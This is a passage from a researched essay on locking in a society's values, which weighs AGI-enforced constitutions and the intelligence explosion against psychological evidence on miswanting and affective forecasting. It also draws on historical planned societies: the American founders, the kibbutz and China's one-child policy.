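| Did the most active users' concepts become less diverse after updates, allowing for other influences? | Slightly, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) |

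In the comparison of individual users, all six measures of diversity fell, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

The sudden changes at version updates are the most interesting result, because most other influences on users would change gradually. But the researchers do not know what caused them. A new version might write differently or attract different tasks, and either could change what people type without changing what they believe. A decline in diversity is also a much weaker effect than lock-in. The study gives a plausible account of how a society might lock in its beliefs by accident, and early signs of one step in that process, but the models it studied have since been replaced.

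### What could still go wrong

**Successors may reinterpret the text.** No constitution covers every future case. An AGI trained in 2040 might have to decide a thousand years later whether "citizen" includes a kind of mind that nobody had imagined when the text was written. Reloading a stored copy of the original AGI provides a consistent interpreter, but the copy has no information about what has happened since it was stored. Someone has to describe the new situation to it, and that person can influence its answer. Teaching the copy about the new world would solve this problem, but would also risk changing its goals, which storing it was supposed to prevent.

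**The choosers may fail to specify what they want.** The scheme depends on giving an AGI exactly the intended goal, and developers' methods for doing this are still imperfect. Hanson doubts that AI systems will have values in a separate part of the mind that stays fixed while everything else changes. Even if they did, an AGI could perfectly preserve a goal that differed slightly from what its makers meant, which would lock in a future they had not chosen.

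**Rivals may intervene.** Hanson expects that even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would meet competitors from other planets in roughly a billion years. If so, no choice would last forever, but one that lasted a billion years would still be by far the most successful act of steering in history. Rivals on Earth are the more serious threat, particularly in the first few decades, when a group is still trying to secure lasting control.

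**The forecast may be wrong.** *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does a large share of the world's research, they argue, progress should become much faster. They expect much less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Hanson is sceptical of any sudden takeover by a single AI. AI has advanced quickly enough since he wrote in 2022 that the arrival of AGI is now less doubtful than the claims that it would give one group a decisive lead, or that medicine, robotics and space travel would advance as fast as software.

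Slower progress would weaken the argument, because other countries would have more time to catch up with the leader and everyone would have more time to notice what was happening. But the mechanisms could still arrive over several centuries. Karnofsky admits that his treatment of lock-in is thin, but he thinks this century could be the most important in history even without lock-in, because it may be the last in which humans as we know them are the main force in world events.

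### Lasting mistakes

Safeguards protect bad choices as well as good ones. A system that restores the original whenever something changes will reverse a moral improvement as reliably as it repairs a corrupted file. A government with such a system in 1700 could have preserved slavery along with its courts and universities, and might have believed it was protecting civilisation.

Good intentions offer little protection, because nearly everyone has a reason to act first. MacAskill notes that it might seem reckless for a democrat to leave open the possibility of a future fascist government, and that a fascist could say the same about democracy. To keep the future open, MacAskill has proposed that humanity reflect for a long time before making any irreversible decisions, and he accepts that this would require locking in some institutions. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to hold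 back competition for that long could itself become the permanent ruler.

The choice might also be rushed. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within twenty-four hours. People setting the course of the future for millions of years might have to decide just as quickly, before any of them had lived with the result.

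## Why people choose what they do not end up liking

People often don't much like what they chose, even when they had plenty of time to decide. Psychologists study such mistakes as errors of affective forecasting, the prediction of how one will feel about a future event. Their experiments cover only minutes, months or a few years, but they compare people's predictions with what people later report, which nobody can do for a choice about the distant future.

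### Three sources of miswanting

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson describe miswanting as wrongly predicting how much one will like something. In *Miswanting*, they attribute these mistakes to imagining the wrong event, holding a wrong theory about oneself, and misreading one's present feelings.

People can misjudge how much they will enjoy an event because they imagine only one version of it. For example, a man whose wife wants to take him to a party pictures a harpist and waiters with silver trays, and says he would rather stay at home. She drags him along and he has a marvellous time, because the party has cheap beer and hula hoops instead. This problem seems to be worse for events further in the future. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) describes a study in which people imagining a good day tomorrow mentioned going out with friends but also a chemistry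 test. For a good day a year away, they imagined only pleasant events.

People can also know exactly what they will get and still misjudge what they will want. Daniel Read and George Loewenstein had students choose in advance the snacks they would eat in a laboratory on three consecutive Mondays. The students tended to order their favourite for some weeks and their second favourite for another, thinking that they would want variety. They were disappointed when they got their second favourite, because a week between snacks was long enough to keep them from tiring of their favourite.

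The third source of error is that people predict how an event will feel from how they feel when they imagine it, and part of that feeling may have another cause. In one experiment, researchers fed some shoppers a quarter pound of blueberry muffins before they entered a grocery store. Among shoppers without their shopping lists, the hungry ones bought more things they had not planned to buy. Hunger made no difference to shoppers who had their lists.

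The list helped because it recorded what the shoppers had decided in a calmer moment, but thinking harder doesn't always help. Students who had to analyse their reasons before choosing between an impressionist print and a humorous cat poster were less satisfied with their choice later. In another study, students predicted how much they would enjoy a bite of spaghetti the next day. Those with time to think expected to enjoy it more in the evening than in the morning, while those the researchers distracted expected to enjoy it more if they were hungry when they made the prediction. Neither the time of day nor the previous day's hunger made a measurable difference to how much they enjoyed the spaghetti.

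### How wrong the predictions are

People usually know whether an event will feel good or bad. Every participant in a simulated dating game predicted a better mood after winning than after losing, and the winners were happier on average. People are much worse at predicting how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. Their most common error is to overestimate its strength or duration, which Wilson and Gilbert call the impact bias.

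In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) looked for this error in three real situations, with happiness rated on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

- **Romance.** Among 532 students, those without a partner predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship, and those who had never gone through a breakup predicted how they would feel two months after one. The researchers compared these predictions with the happiness of students who had experienced each event.
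- **Tenure.** At the University of Texas, 33 assistant professors predicted how happy they would be over the next ten years if they did or did not get tenure, a permanent post. Another 67 people who had already been through the decision reported how happy they were.
- **An election.** The researchers questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in 1994, when George W. Bush defeated Ann Richards to become governor of Texas. They reached 25 of them by telephone a month later, in groups of 10 and 15.

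| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| New relationship, about six months on | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Breakup, about two months on | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Tenure granted, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure denied, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Own candidate won, one month on | 4.90 | 4.40 |
| Own candidate lost, one month on | 4.07 | 5.33 |

The assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points in happiness in the first five years, but the actual difference was about half a point. *Miswanting* describes the people who failed to get tenure as no less happy than those who succeeded, but the data can't establish this because only seven people in the sample had been denied tenure within the previous five years. With answers as varied as these, researchers would need roughly 130 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real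 difference of half a point.

The professors also predicted years six to ten fairly accurately. They expected a difference of 0.68 points, and the researchers found one of 0.59. They knew they would largely recover from a refusal, but thought it would take longer than it did.

The election study has the smallest sample but the best design, because the same people made the predictions and reported the results, and none of them could decide the outcome. It also suggests that the losing side recovered by coming to think better of the winner. Before the vote, Richards's supporters gave Bush an average rating of 2.93 out of 7 as a potential governor and expected to think the same a month after he won. A month after his win, their rating had risen to 3.60, although he had not yet taken office.

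These studies are better evidence that people overestimate the misery bad events will cause than that they overestimate the pleasure of good ones. When Gilbert and his colleagues combined the three studies, the bias for bad events had an effect size of about 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. For good events, it was between 0.02 and 0.12. People choosing a future may therefore make their worst mistakes about the alternatives they reject. If they exaggerate how miserable life would be under a rival system, they may accept great hardship to avoid it.

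Some good events do disappoint people. Smith, Jepson and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting and misremembering*, surveyed patients who received kidney transplants. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), the patients expected their quality of life to be about 25 points higher on a 100-point scale a year after the operation, but reported an improvement of only 15 points. A mistake about the size of a benefit leads to a bad choice only if it changes which option looks best, and these patients would presumably have wanted the operation even if they had expected 15 points.

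### Attention to the wrong things

One cause of the impact bias is focalism, the tendency to think about one event and overlook the other things that will affect one's feelings. A student who imagines the day after a big football match thinks about the result and forgets the essay due on Friday. When researchers had students list what else they would be doing in the days after a match, the students predicted less extreme feelings, and their predictions were more accurate.

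In a related study about choosing where to live, *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to +5, and others rated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities. Students in both regions expected Californians to be happier by about 0.6 points, but the actual difference was 0.01.

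As the students expected, Californians were more satisfied with their winter weather. The difference was about four points, but it hardly affected how satisfied they were with their lives, since people rarely think about the climate when they consider how their lives are going. The predicted difference in overall satisfaction disappeared when the researchers controlled for how satisfied people expected a Californian to be with the winter weather.

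People who know something from experience make this mistake less often. Schkade and Kahneman also asked 119 students about the moods of paraplegics. Students who had never known a paraplegic thought bad moods would be more common than good ones, by 43% to 32%. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative thought good moods would be more common, by 53% to 20%.

Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) studied students just before a lottery assigned them to dormitories for three years. The students expected that a year later they would be much happier in a desirable dormitory than in an undesirable one, but the two groups turned out to be almost equally happy. When making their predictions, the students had concentrated on the buildings' physical features, which varied a great deal, and neglected social life, which varied less but which they considered more important. Because the students did not choose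 their dormitories, the result can't be due to cheerful people picking the worse buildings.

### Getting used to it

People also underestimate how quickly they will adapt. In a later article also called *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe how this adaptation happens. An unexpected event attracts a person's attention and causes a strong feeling. Once the person has explained the event, it seems more ordinary, and they think about it less often and feel less when they do. People leave this out of their predictions because they explain events quickly and often unconsciously.

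This happens with good events as well as bad ones. In one experiment, researchers gave people in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. Five minutes later, people were in a better mood if the card's text made the gift hard to explain. Other people, who only predicted how they would feel, expected the opposite.

After bad events, people are also motivated to find explanations that make them feel better. Gilbert and his colleagues call the mental habits that do this a "psychological immune system", and people's failure to anticipate them "immune neglect". To test the idea, they had students apply for a well-paid job tasting ice cream, then rejected them all. Ten minutes later, students felt better if they had been rejected by a single judge who asked irrelevant questions than by a panel that asked relevant ones, since one person's opinion is easy to dismiss. The students had not expected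 this to affect how they felt.

People are often happier with irreversible choices because they work harder to accept what they can't change. In another experiment, students in a photography course gave away one of their two favourite prints. Some could swap the prints within a few days, and others could not. Nine days later, after the swap period had ended, the students who had never been allowed to swap liked the print they kept more than the others did. A generation that made an irrevocable choice for its society might therefore become happier with that choice than one that kept its options open, whether or not the choice was good.

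Healthy people make a similar mistake about illness. *Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis*, a 2005 study by Jason Riis and colleagues, compared healthy people with patients on dialysis, a treatment that filters the blood when the kidneys fail. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average mood was 0.7 for the patients and 0.8 for the healthy people. The healthy people thought their mood would be −0.4 if they were patients. They also underestimated their current moods, which may explain part of the error.

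People don't adapt to everything. The Midwestern students still disliked their winters. The Happier Lives Institute argues that people adapt less to depression and chronic pain because these conditions keep drawing their attention, and that this is why outsiders underestimate how bad they are. Assuming that future people would get used to anything would be a different forecasting error, and possibly a worse one.

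### Whether the questions create the bias

In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Linda Levine, Lench and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated the impact bias by asking confusing questions. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how they will feel "in general" some time later, then afterwards ask how they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and her colleagues think many people take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think about the event. Even if these people predict that feeling correctly, they will seem to have made a mistake. Focalism is a different problem, in which people understand the question but get the answer wrong.

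In 2012 the group reviewed earlier studies and found that people's predictions of their feelings were much less accurate when they reported their general feelings after a delay than when they reported their feelings about the event itself, or either kind of feeling immediately after it. In the group's own experiments, explaining the question more clearly greatly reduced the bias.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the review had left out studies that did not fit and misclassified others. The dispute was largely about seven studies in which people reported immediately how they felt about an event. Levine's group had found no bias in these, with an average error of −0.01 standard deviations. Wilson and Gilbert reclassified four of the seven and got 0.50, a moderate bias. Seven studies are too few to settle the matter when the result depends so much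 on how they are classified.

They also objected that people questioned only two minutes after an event must still be thinking about it, so the review should have counted their answers as immediate. Levine's group tested this with a newspaper story about a child's death. Ninety-four people read a summary and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole story, and three other groups read it in full.

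| Group | How bad they felt (9-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 4.92 |
| Readers, immediately afterwards | 4.33 |
| Readers, after a few questions about the writing | 3.41 |
| Readers, after a two-minute neutral video | 2.93 |

The difference between the prediction and the immediate reports was not statistically significant, though a small bias is still possible. The other two differences were large. Levine's group therefore reproduced Gilbert's result using his own filler questions, which is good evidence that the effect is real. They also showed that the effect depends heavily on whether people are still thinking about the event.

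Heather Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in larger samples of 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted the intensity of their emotions about the event fairly well, but were less accurate about how often they would feel those emotions and about their general mood. This supports the 1994 study's finding about losing voters, which was based on a handful of people.

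The kind of accuracy that matters depends on the choice. Someone moving to California to be happier needs to predict their general mood. Someone deciding whether to break a promise may care more about how they will feel whenever they remember it. Both kinds matter when choosing a whole society, because its inhabitants can like it by enjoying their lives there or by approving of it when they think about it. The impact bias is mainly a mistake about enjoyment, and is little evidence of whether they would approve.

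### Underestimating one's own changes

A person's prediction of what they will like also goes wrong when they later change. In *The end of history illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied the personalities, values and tastes of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than people ten years younger predicted. For example, a typical forty-year-old remembered changing more since thirty than a typical thirty-year-old expected to change by forty.

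The mistake could cost people money. On average, they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play now.

One objection is that people may exaggerate how much they have changed in the past, in which case their predictions about the future could be right. Quoidbach and his colleagues compared the answers about personality with a survey that had tested several thousand Americans twice, about ten years apart, and concluded that people really were underestimating future change. But this check covered only personality, and someone who wants to make a society's values permanent needs to know whether people also underestimate changes in their values.

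There is also a statistical problem. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition in her life, and her rating is equally likely to rise or fall by one point over ten years. Her best single prediction is her current rating, even if she is certain it will change. If everyone predicted this way, the average predicted change would be zero and the average size of the actual change would be one point, even though nobody was under an illusion. This objection is weaker for the questions about tastes, where people said whether they would still have the same favourite music or food.

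Harris and Busseri (2019) questioned whether the illusion extends to life satisfaction, and Quoidbach and his colleagues defended it in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020). The evidence is strongest for ordinary tastes and personality traits. Even so, the illusion is a reason to be cautious about any technology that would let people make their present values permanent, because the people most tempted to use it would be those who believed their values had finished changing.

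### Wanting without expecting to like

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates wanting from liking in another way. He uses "liking" for the pleasure of a reward, such as a sweet taste, and "wanting" for the pull that the reward, or something associated with it, exerts on behaviour. Different brain systems produce the two, and wanting depends much more on dopamine.

Much of the evidence comes from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do. Researchers can therefore measure liking by watching these reactions. Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of the brain would not seek food, and would starve if nobody fed them, but still licked their lips at sugar. In later work, mice with unusually high dopamine levels ran faster toward a sweet reward without showing more pleasure when they tasted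 it.

People who miswant, in Gilbert and Wilson's sense, expect to enjoy something and don't. Wanting in Berridge's sense can be strong even without that expectation. A person with an addiction may know that the next dose will bring little pleasure and crave it anyway. To separate wanting from expected pleasure, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge (2000) raised dopamine activity in the brains of rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar. The rats pressed much harder when a signal they associated with sugar came on, and slowed down when it stopped. If they had come to expect more pleasure from sugar, they should have pressed harder the whole time.

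A better forecast would correct a miswant but not a craving. The difference also affects how outsiders can judge whether people like the society they live in. If people there spend their days eagerly pursuing something, that is evidence they want it, but they may not enjoy it much.

### From personal choices to the far future

People's ability to predict whether an experience will feel good or bad probably carries over best to the long-run future. Anyone can predict that future people with minds like ours will dislike hunger, pain and fear. But Wilson and Gilbert note that people predict most accurately for kinds of events they have experienced, and no one has lived for a thousand years or existed as software. In *Misimagining the unimaginable*, Ubel, Schwarz and colleagues find that people often mispredict the emotional effects of unfamiliar circumstances.

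People can mispredict their own emotions even in familiar surroundings. In one study, women predicted that they would feel mainly angry if a job interviewer asked them sexually harassing questions, but women who actually faced these questions were mostly afraid. A new political system would change many relationships like the one between interviewer and applicant at once, including who can safely complain to whom.

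Focalism may be worse for distant futures, because people describe them by what makes them different from the present. A plan might promise that nobody will have to work, or that people will live on other planets. The people living in that future would also have neighbours, ailments and quarrels, which the plan leaves out. Schkade and Kahneman began their research, funded by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American energy research organisation, to find out how well people can predict how a changed climate would affect future generations. They suspected that people would exaggerate the effects of global warming on happiness. But their study compared students in two prosperous regions, so while it is useful evidence about milder winters, it is very weak evidence about failed harvests or flooded cities.

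People sometimes underestimate future feelings too, so they can't correct their predictions by assuming that every future will affect people less than they expect. The Happier Lives Institute describes "future anhedonia", the belief that the same event will produce weaker feelings in the future than it would now. For example, people expect to enjoy a cash prize less if they win it later. The impact bias could lead people to exaggerate how much a new society will change its members' happiness, while future anhedonia could lead them to care too little about people in the year 3000.

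People making personal choices can learn from the results, though they don't always learn well. The kidney patients remembered their lives before the transplant as worse than they had said at the time, which hid part of their disappointment. People choosing for the distant future can't learn this way, because they will die before the results are known.

Another remedy is to ask someone who has had the experience. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert and his colleagues found that women predicted their enjoyment of a speed date more accurately when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the same man than when they saw his profile and photograph. But nobody can ask the inhabitants of a society that doesn't exist yet. People can try out parts of it on a small scale, but a ten-year trial with volunteers wouldn't show how their great-grandchildren would feel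 about having no alternative.

The experiments also mostly concern people predicting their own feelings, but people misjudge the needs of others too, even when those others are alive and could tell them. In a study by Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley (2020), charity donors guessed how important various needs were to homeless people, on a scale of 1 to 10. They guessed 8.84 for physical needs such as food, but only 6.81 for psychological needs such as a sense of purpose. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5. A plan for the distant future that concentrated on food, health and safety could similarly underrate the psychological needs of everyone who lived under it.

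Future inhabitants also differ from the patients and professors because they will not have gone through the change. Someone imagining blindness tends to imagine going blind rather than having been blind for years. A person born into a society without privacy or paid work would have no earlier life to miss, and might never need to adapt. The choosers would then be wrong to predict misery, but the inhabitants might be content only because their preferences had formed around what was available.

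## Societies that got what they planned

Some societies have lived for decades under arrangements that somebody designed, longer than the experiments on misprediction lasted. Letters, censuses and surveys show what people thought of the result.

A historical case is evidence of disappointment only if it meets four conditions.

1. Some group set a goal in advance.
2. The society largely reached it.
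3. The group's plan helped to bring this about.
4. Somebody then judged the result to be worse than the group had expected.

The society must have reached its goal, which excludes failed plans such as the Great Leap Forward. China's leaders launched it in 1958 to create abundance, and it caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The plan must also have contributed to the result, so a government doesn't qualify if it takes credit for something that was already happening, for example by running a literacy campaign in a country where nearly every child goes to school.

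Few well-documented cases come close to passing, and anyone who picks them already knows how they turned out. Satisfied societies also attract less study. Suppose 100 societies reach a planned goal and 10 of them regret it. If historians write about eight of those 10 but only nine of the other 90, nearly half of the cases they cover will be disappointments. The World Health Organization set out in 1959 to eradicate smallpox and declared it gone in 1980. Hardly anyone regrets this, so it rarely comes up in discussions of plans and their consequences. The cases below can therefore show how a planned outcome disappoints people, but not how often. The longest covers less than 250 years, a very short time compared with the long-run future.

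### The American founders

The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 wanted a republican government strong enough to hold the states together and durable enough to serve their descendants. The Constitution they wrote is still in force. But in *The Founders' Disappointments* (2021), the political scientist Dennis Rasmussen finds that most of the leading founders who lived under it for long came to feel anxious or despairing about the country. The title of his book, *Fears of a Setting Sun*, comes from a remark Benjamin Franklin made as the delegates signed. Franklin said he had often wondered whether the half-sun carved on George Washington's chair was rising or setting, and was happy to know at last that it was rising. According to Origins' *Such a Disappointment*, Rasmussen counts fourteen major founders who ended up disillusioned. The four he studies most closely had different reasons.

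| Founder | Role in 1787 | Main reason for despair |
|---|---|---|
| George Washington | President of the Convention | Political parties were tearing the country apart |
| Alexander Hamilton | Delegate | The federal government was too weak |
| John Adams | Envoy in London | Americans put private gain before the public good |
| Thomas Jefferson | Envoy in Paris | North and South were dividing over the spread of slavery, and the central government was gaining power |

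Hamilton wanted a more powerful central government and Jefferson a less powerful one, so no amendment could have satisfied both. The Constitution was a bargain between people who agreed on its text but not on what kind of country it should produce. Assadi counts such bargains as choices, but some parties are likely to be disappointed even if everyone keeps to the bargain.

Washington is the best example of a chooser who expected better. He presided over the Constitutional Convention and hoped for a government above party. Within a few years he was complaining of "internal dissentions", and by the end of his life he was certain that the country was heading for "some awful crisis". Hamilton hardly counts as disappointed, because he had worried at the Convention that the new government would be too feeble to survive. In a letter of early 1802, part of which appears in Jacobin's *The Founders'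 Own Second Thoughts* (2026), he described himself as still propping up a "frail and worthless fabric". Adams had low expectations too, and in January 1776, before independence, he doubted that Americans had enough public virtue for a republic.

Jefferson had been the most optimistic of the four, but the Missouri crisis of 1819–21, a dispute over whether slavery could spread into new states, shook him. In *Thomas Jefferson to John Holmes*, written in April 1820, he regretted that he would die believing that the sons of "the generation of '76" were about to throw away what their fathers had won. But he had taken no part in the Convention, and his letter is more about the hopes of the Revolution than the design of the Constitution.

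Much of this despair was a prediction of collapse, and it was mostly wrong. The Constitution outlived all of them, although the civil war that Jefferson feared did begin thirty-five years after his death. The founders' dislike of what the republic had produced, as distinct from their fear that it would fall, is easier to see in their reactions to democracy. As AEI's *Democracy and the American Revolution* points out, the revolutionaries aimed to protect liberty and scarcely mentioned democracy in 1776. The historian Gordon Wood writes that the bustling democratic society that followed was "not the society the revolutionary leaders had wanted or expected". Adams and Hamilton got the lasting republic they had worked for, but also a style of politics that nobody had planned and both distrusted. Any plan for a society covers only some of its features, and people can be disappointed by the rest.

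A review of Rasmussen's book for the Federalist Society questions whether letters can reveal what the founders really felt. Some scholars think Jefferson exaggerated his gloom for the benefit of Holmes, who used the letter to further his own political ambitions. Jefferson was also deep in debt and his health was beginning to fail, and Hamilton was writing after Jefferson, his great rival, had won the presidency. Private misfortunes may have coloured their views of the country. These doubts are reasonable about any single letter, but they are less persuasive about fourteen men whose fortunes and politics differed so much.

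James Madison is the most notable exception. He lost on 40 of his 71 proposals at the Convention, and when it closed he thought the Constitution radically defective. Yet he became one of its great admirers and stayed confident in it until he died in 1836. In an essay for the John Adams Institute, Rasmussen attributes this partly to Madison's even temper and partly to his long life, during which the Constitution survived a war and several crises. Madison also expected less of politics than the others did, and never assumed that citizens would rise above party or regularly sacrifice their own interests. If this explanation is right, his satisfaction depended more on what he had thought possible than on how much of his own plan was adopted.

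Americans can amend the Constitution if two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states agree, and they have done so 27 times. An amendment of 1804 adapted presidential elections to political parties, which the framers had not planned for. But no amendment could get rid of parties or make citizens more virtuous. Slavery ended only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Jefferson's despair did little to help the enslaved, because by 1820 he was defending slavery's westward expansion.

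### The kibbutz

Jewish immigrants founded the first kibbutz, Degania, near the Sea of Galilee in 1910. Most of the others followed in the 1930s and 1940s. The founders were often young socialists from Eastern Europe who hoped to create an egalitarian society, and even a new kind of person who would care more about the group than about himself. Members gave their property and earnings to the community, which gave them food, clothes and other goods. They ate together in a dining hall. Their children lived in separate houses, which was meant to free women from housework and teach children to cooperate.

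This worked for decades. Members with very different jobs received equal shares, and for many years lived better than the average Israeli. Membership grew to about 125,000 by around 1990. The Forward's *Why the idea of an egalitarian kibbutz was always a myth* objects that kibbutzim weren't egalitarian at all, because they screened applicants. Screening is a good reason to doubt that a whole country could live this way, since a country can't select its citizens. But those who got in still shared equally, which was the founders' goal.

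The new kind of person proved harder to produce, and each generation was less committed to the ideology than the one before. Stanford Magazine explains that most of the early arrivals came because they believed in the project, while their descendants were born into it.

#### Who left, and what changed

The economist Ran Abramitzky used linked census records to find out who left kibbutzim. Of 1,577 people aged 21 to 54 who lived on a kibbutz in 1983, 343 (about 22%) had left by 1995. The educated and the highly skilled were the most likely to leave, as one would expect if they could earn more elsewhere. People who move from villages to cities also tend to be better educated, but the tendency was stronger among those leaving kibbutzim.

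Overall, members left at a lower rate than people in other rural areas, probably because leaving was so expensive. They owned no houses or savings, and their parents had nothing to give them. Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house". The low departure rate is therefore weak evidence that the people who stayed were content.

Kibbutzim changed their pay rules after a crisis in the late 1980s. Many had borrowed too much, and Israel's new technology companies were offering skilled workers far more than an equal share. From the late 1990s, kibbutzim began to let members keep part of their earnings and pool the rest. By 2004 most had adopted this "safety net" model, and only about 15% still shared everything equally. Mothers had often led the demand to end the children's houses, and by the early 1990s nearly all kibbutz children were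 already sleeping at home with their parents.

#### What the founders got wrong

The disappointed people were mainly the founders' children and grandchildren, who left or voted for new rules. The founders may have judged their own interests well. They were young, nobody knew who would turn out to be productive or healthy, and malaria could keep half the workforce in bed on a given day. Equal sharing was valuable insurance for them, but it was closer to a very high tax for an engineer in 1995 who already knew what her skills were worth.

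They wrongly expected that a collective upbringing would make their children want the same life. Unlike the impact bias, which concerns one's own feelings, this error concerns other people's values and circumstances, and it is the one that matters most to anyone planning for distant descendants.

Debt and outside wages probably explain when the change happened, and they could explain why it happened even if members weren't disappointed in equality itself. Ideology also mattered. Kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal sharing than those in the other, although the crisis affected both.

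According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Capitalist Kibbutz* (2022), the new pay rules also increased members' support for wage differences and reduced their support for joint ownership of the means of production. But their belief in Marx's idea that people should contribute what they can and receive what they need did not change. Members seem to have given up the founders' methods more readily than the founders' ideals. Because the reforms made members more favourable to markets, their later approval is poor evidence of how unhappy they had been before.

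Of the cases considered here, the kibbutz was the easiest to undo. Members could leave, and a community could vote to change its rules without outside permission. There were more than 250 kibbutzim, so cautious ones could first see how changes turned out for their neighbours. The founders deserve some of the credit because they valued the freedom to leave as well as equality, even though they made leaving hard by abolishing private property.

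### China's one-child policy

In September 1980 the Chinese Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child. The aim was to keep the population below 1.2 billion at the end of the century. Officials enforced the policy with fines and, in many places, with forced abortions and sterilisations. One exception let couples in much of the countryside have a second child if their first was a girl. The 2000 census counted about 1.27 billion people, so the government missed its target but did get far fewer births.

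The Chinese government later wanted more births, so it allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021. Births rose to about 18 million in 2016 and then fell steeply. Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026) gives the official figures for the latest five years.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Births (millions)** | 10.62 | 9.56 | 9.02 | 9.54 | 7.92 |

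China recorded 11.31 million deaths in 2025, and its population shrank by 3.39 million. People aged 65 or over now make up 15.9% of the population, almost as many as the 16.4% who are 15 or younger, according to *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026), from the Shanghai business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). The government is trying to stabilise the number of births. It increased childcare places by 16% in 2025, and its childcare subsidies for 2026 had reached 25 million people by July.

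#### How much the policy caused

Chinese officials have credited birth control with preventing 400 million births. The demographers Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang consider this greatly exaggerated. The average number of children per woman had fallen from nearly six in 1970 to under three in 1979, before the one-child policy began. Births also fell in other countries that had similar birth rates in 1970, as people became richer and better educated.

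In 2017 Daniel Goodkind, another demographer, defended a figure close to the official one. He used the experience of other countries to estimate what would have happened in China without birth restrictions, and concluded that by 2015 the restrictions had made the population 360 to 520 million smaller.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to count the whole birth control programme or only the one-child limit. Goodkind's estimate covers the whole programme since the early 1970s, when the state was already pressing couples to marry later, wait longer between children and have fewer of them. Fertility fell steeply in that decade, and the one-child limit can't have caused that fall because it came afterwards. The programme as a whole probably contributed a great deal to the decline. The one-child limit reinforced the decline when it was already well under way, and nobody knows precisely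 by how much.

The policy also explains only part of China's low birth rate today. South Korea never limited couples to one child, and its birth rate is among the lowest in the world. Births in China did not recover after the limit ended, which suggests that other causes, such as later marriage and the cost of raising a child, have become more important. This case therefore meets the condition about causes least clearly of the three.

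#### What the state failed to foresee

The Party expected the population to age. Its open letter of 1980 predicted that ageing would not appear for at least forty years, and that the country could adopt a different policy after about thirty. Both predictions were fairly good. But the planners seem to have assumed that people would have more children once the state allowed it.

The state chose the one-child policy and was also the main party disappointed by it, though by 2016 different people were running the state. Couples who wanted a second child disliked the policy from the start, but they never chose it. The limit also made an existing preference for sons much more harmful, because a couple allowed only one child had a stronger motive to abort a girl. In 2025 there were still 111.5 newborn boys for every 100 girls, compared with a normal range of 103 to 107.

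The government could abolish its rule at once, but it can't undo the effect on the population. Suppose 100 women have one child each, which is close to China's current rate. At the present sex ratio, about 47 of the children will be girls. If all 47 grow up and have two children each, they will have 94 children, fewer than the 100 born in the previous generation, even though the number of births per woman has doubled.

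### Whether disappointment corrects a course

In *Shifting Involvements* (1982), the economist Albert Hirschman theorized that disappointment is the main reason Western societies alternate between absorption in private life and enthusiasm for public causes. He had in mind the private comforts of the 1950s, the protests of the 1960s and the return to private life in the 1970s.

Hirschman starts with people who expect buying things to make them happy. Bianchi (2015) explains in *Disappointment and Public action* that he thought durable goods, such as cars and refrigerators, were particularly likely to disappoint buyers. A meal gives pleasure every time someone is hungry, but a refrigerator soon provides only comfort, which its owner takes for granted. As such disappointments accumulate, people begin to question their way of life as well as their purchases. Hirschman describes this as a conflict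 between preferences and "meta-preferences", or preferences about what to want. For example, a man may want a bigger car but wish he cared about something else.

Public causes then look attractive, partly because people recovering from one disappointment underestimate the drawbacks of the alternative. People can also enjoy working for a cause. Economists usually calculate the benefit of an action by subtracting the effort from the result, but Hirschman thought that in public life people often add the two together. In the London Review of Books, Jon Elster answered that this pleasure depends on believing in the goal, and that people who take part only for the experience will find it stale. His point also applies to planned societies, because the builders can enjoy working toward a goal, but their successors can enjoy only the result.

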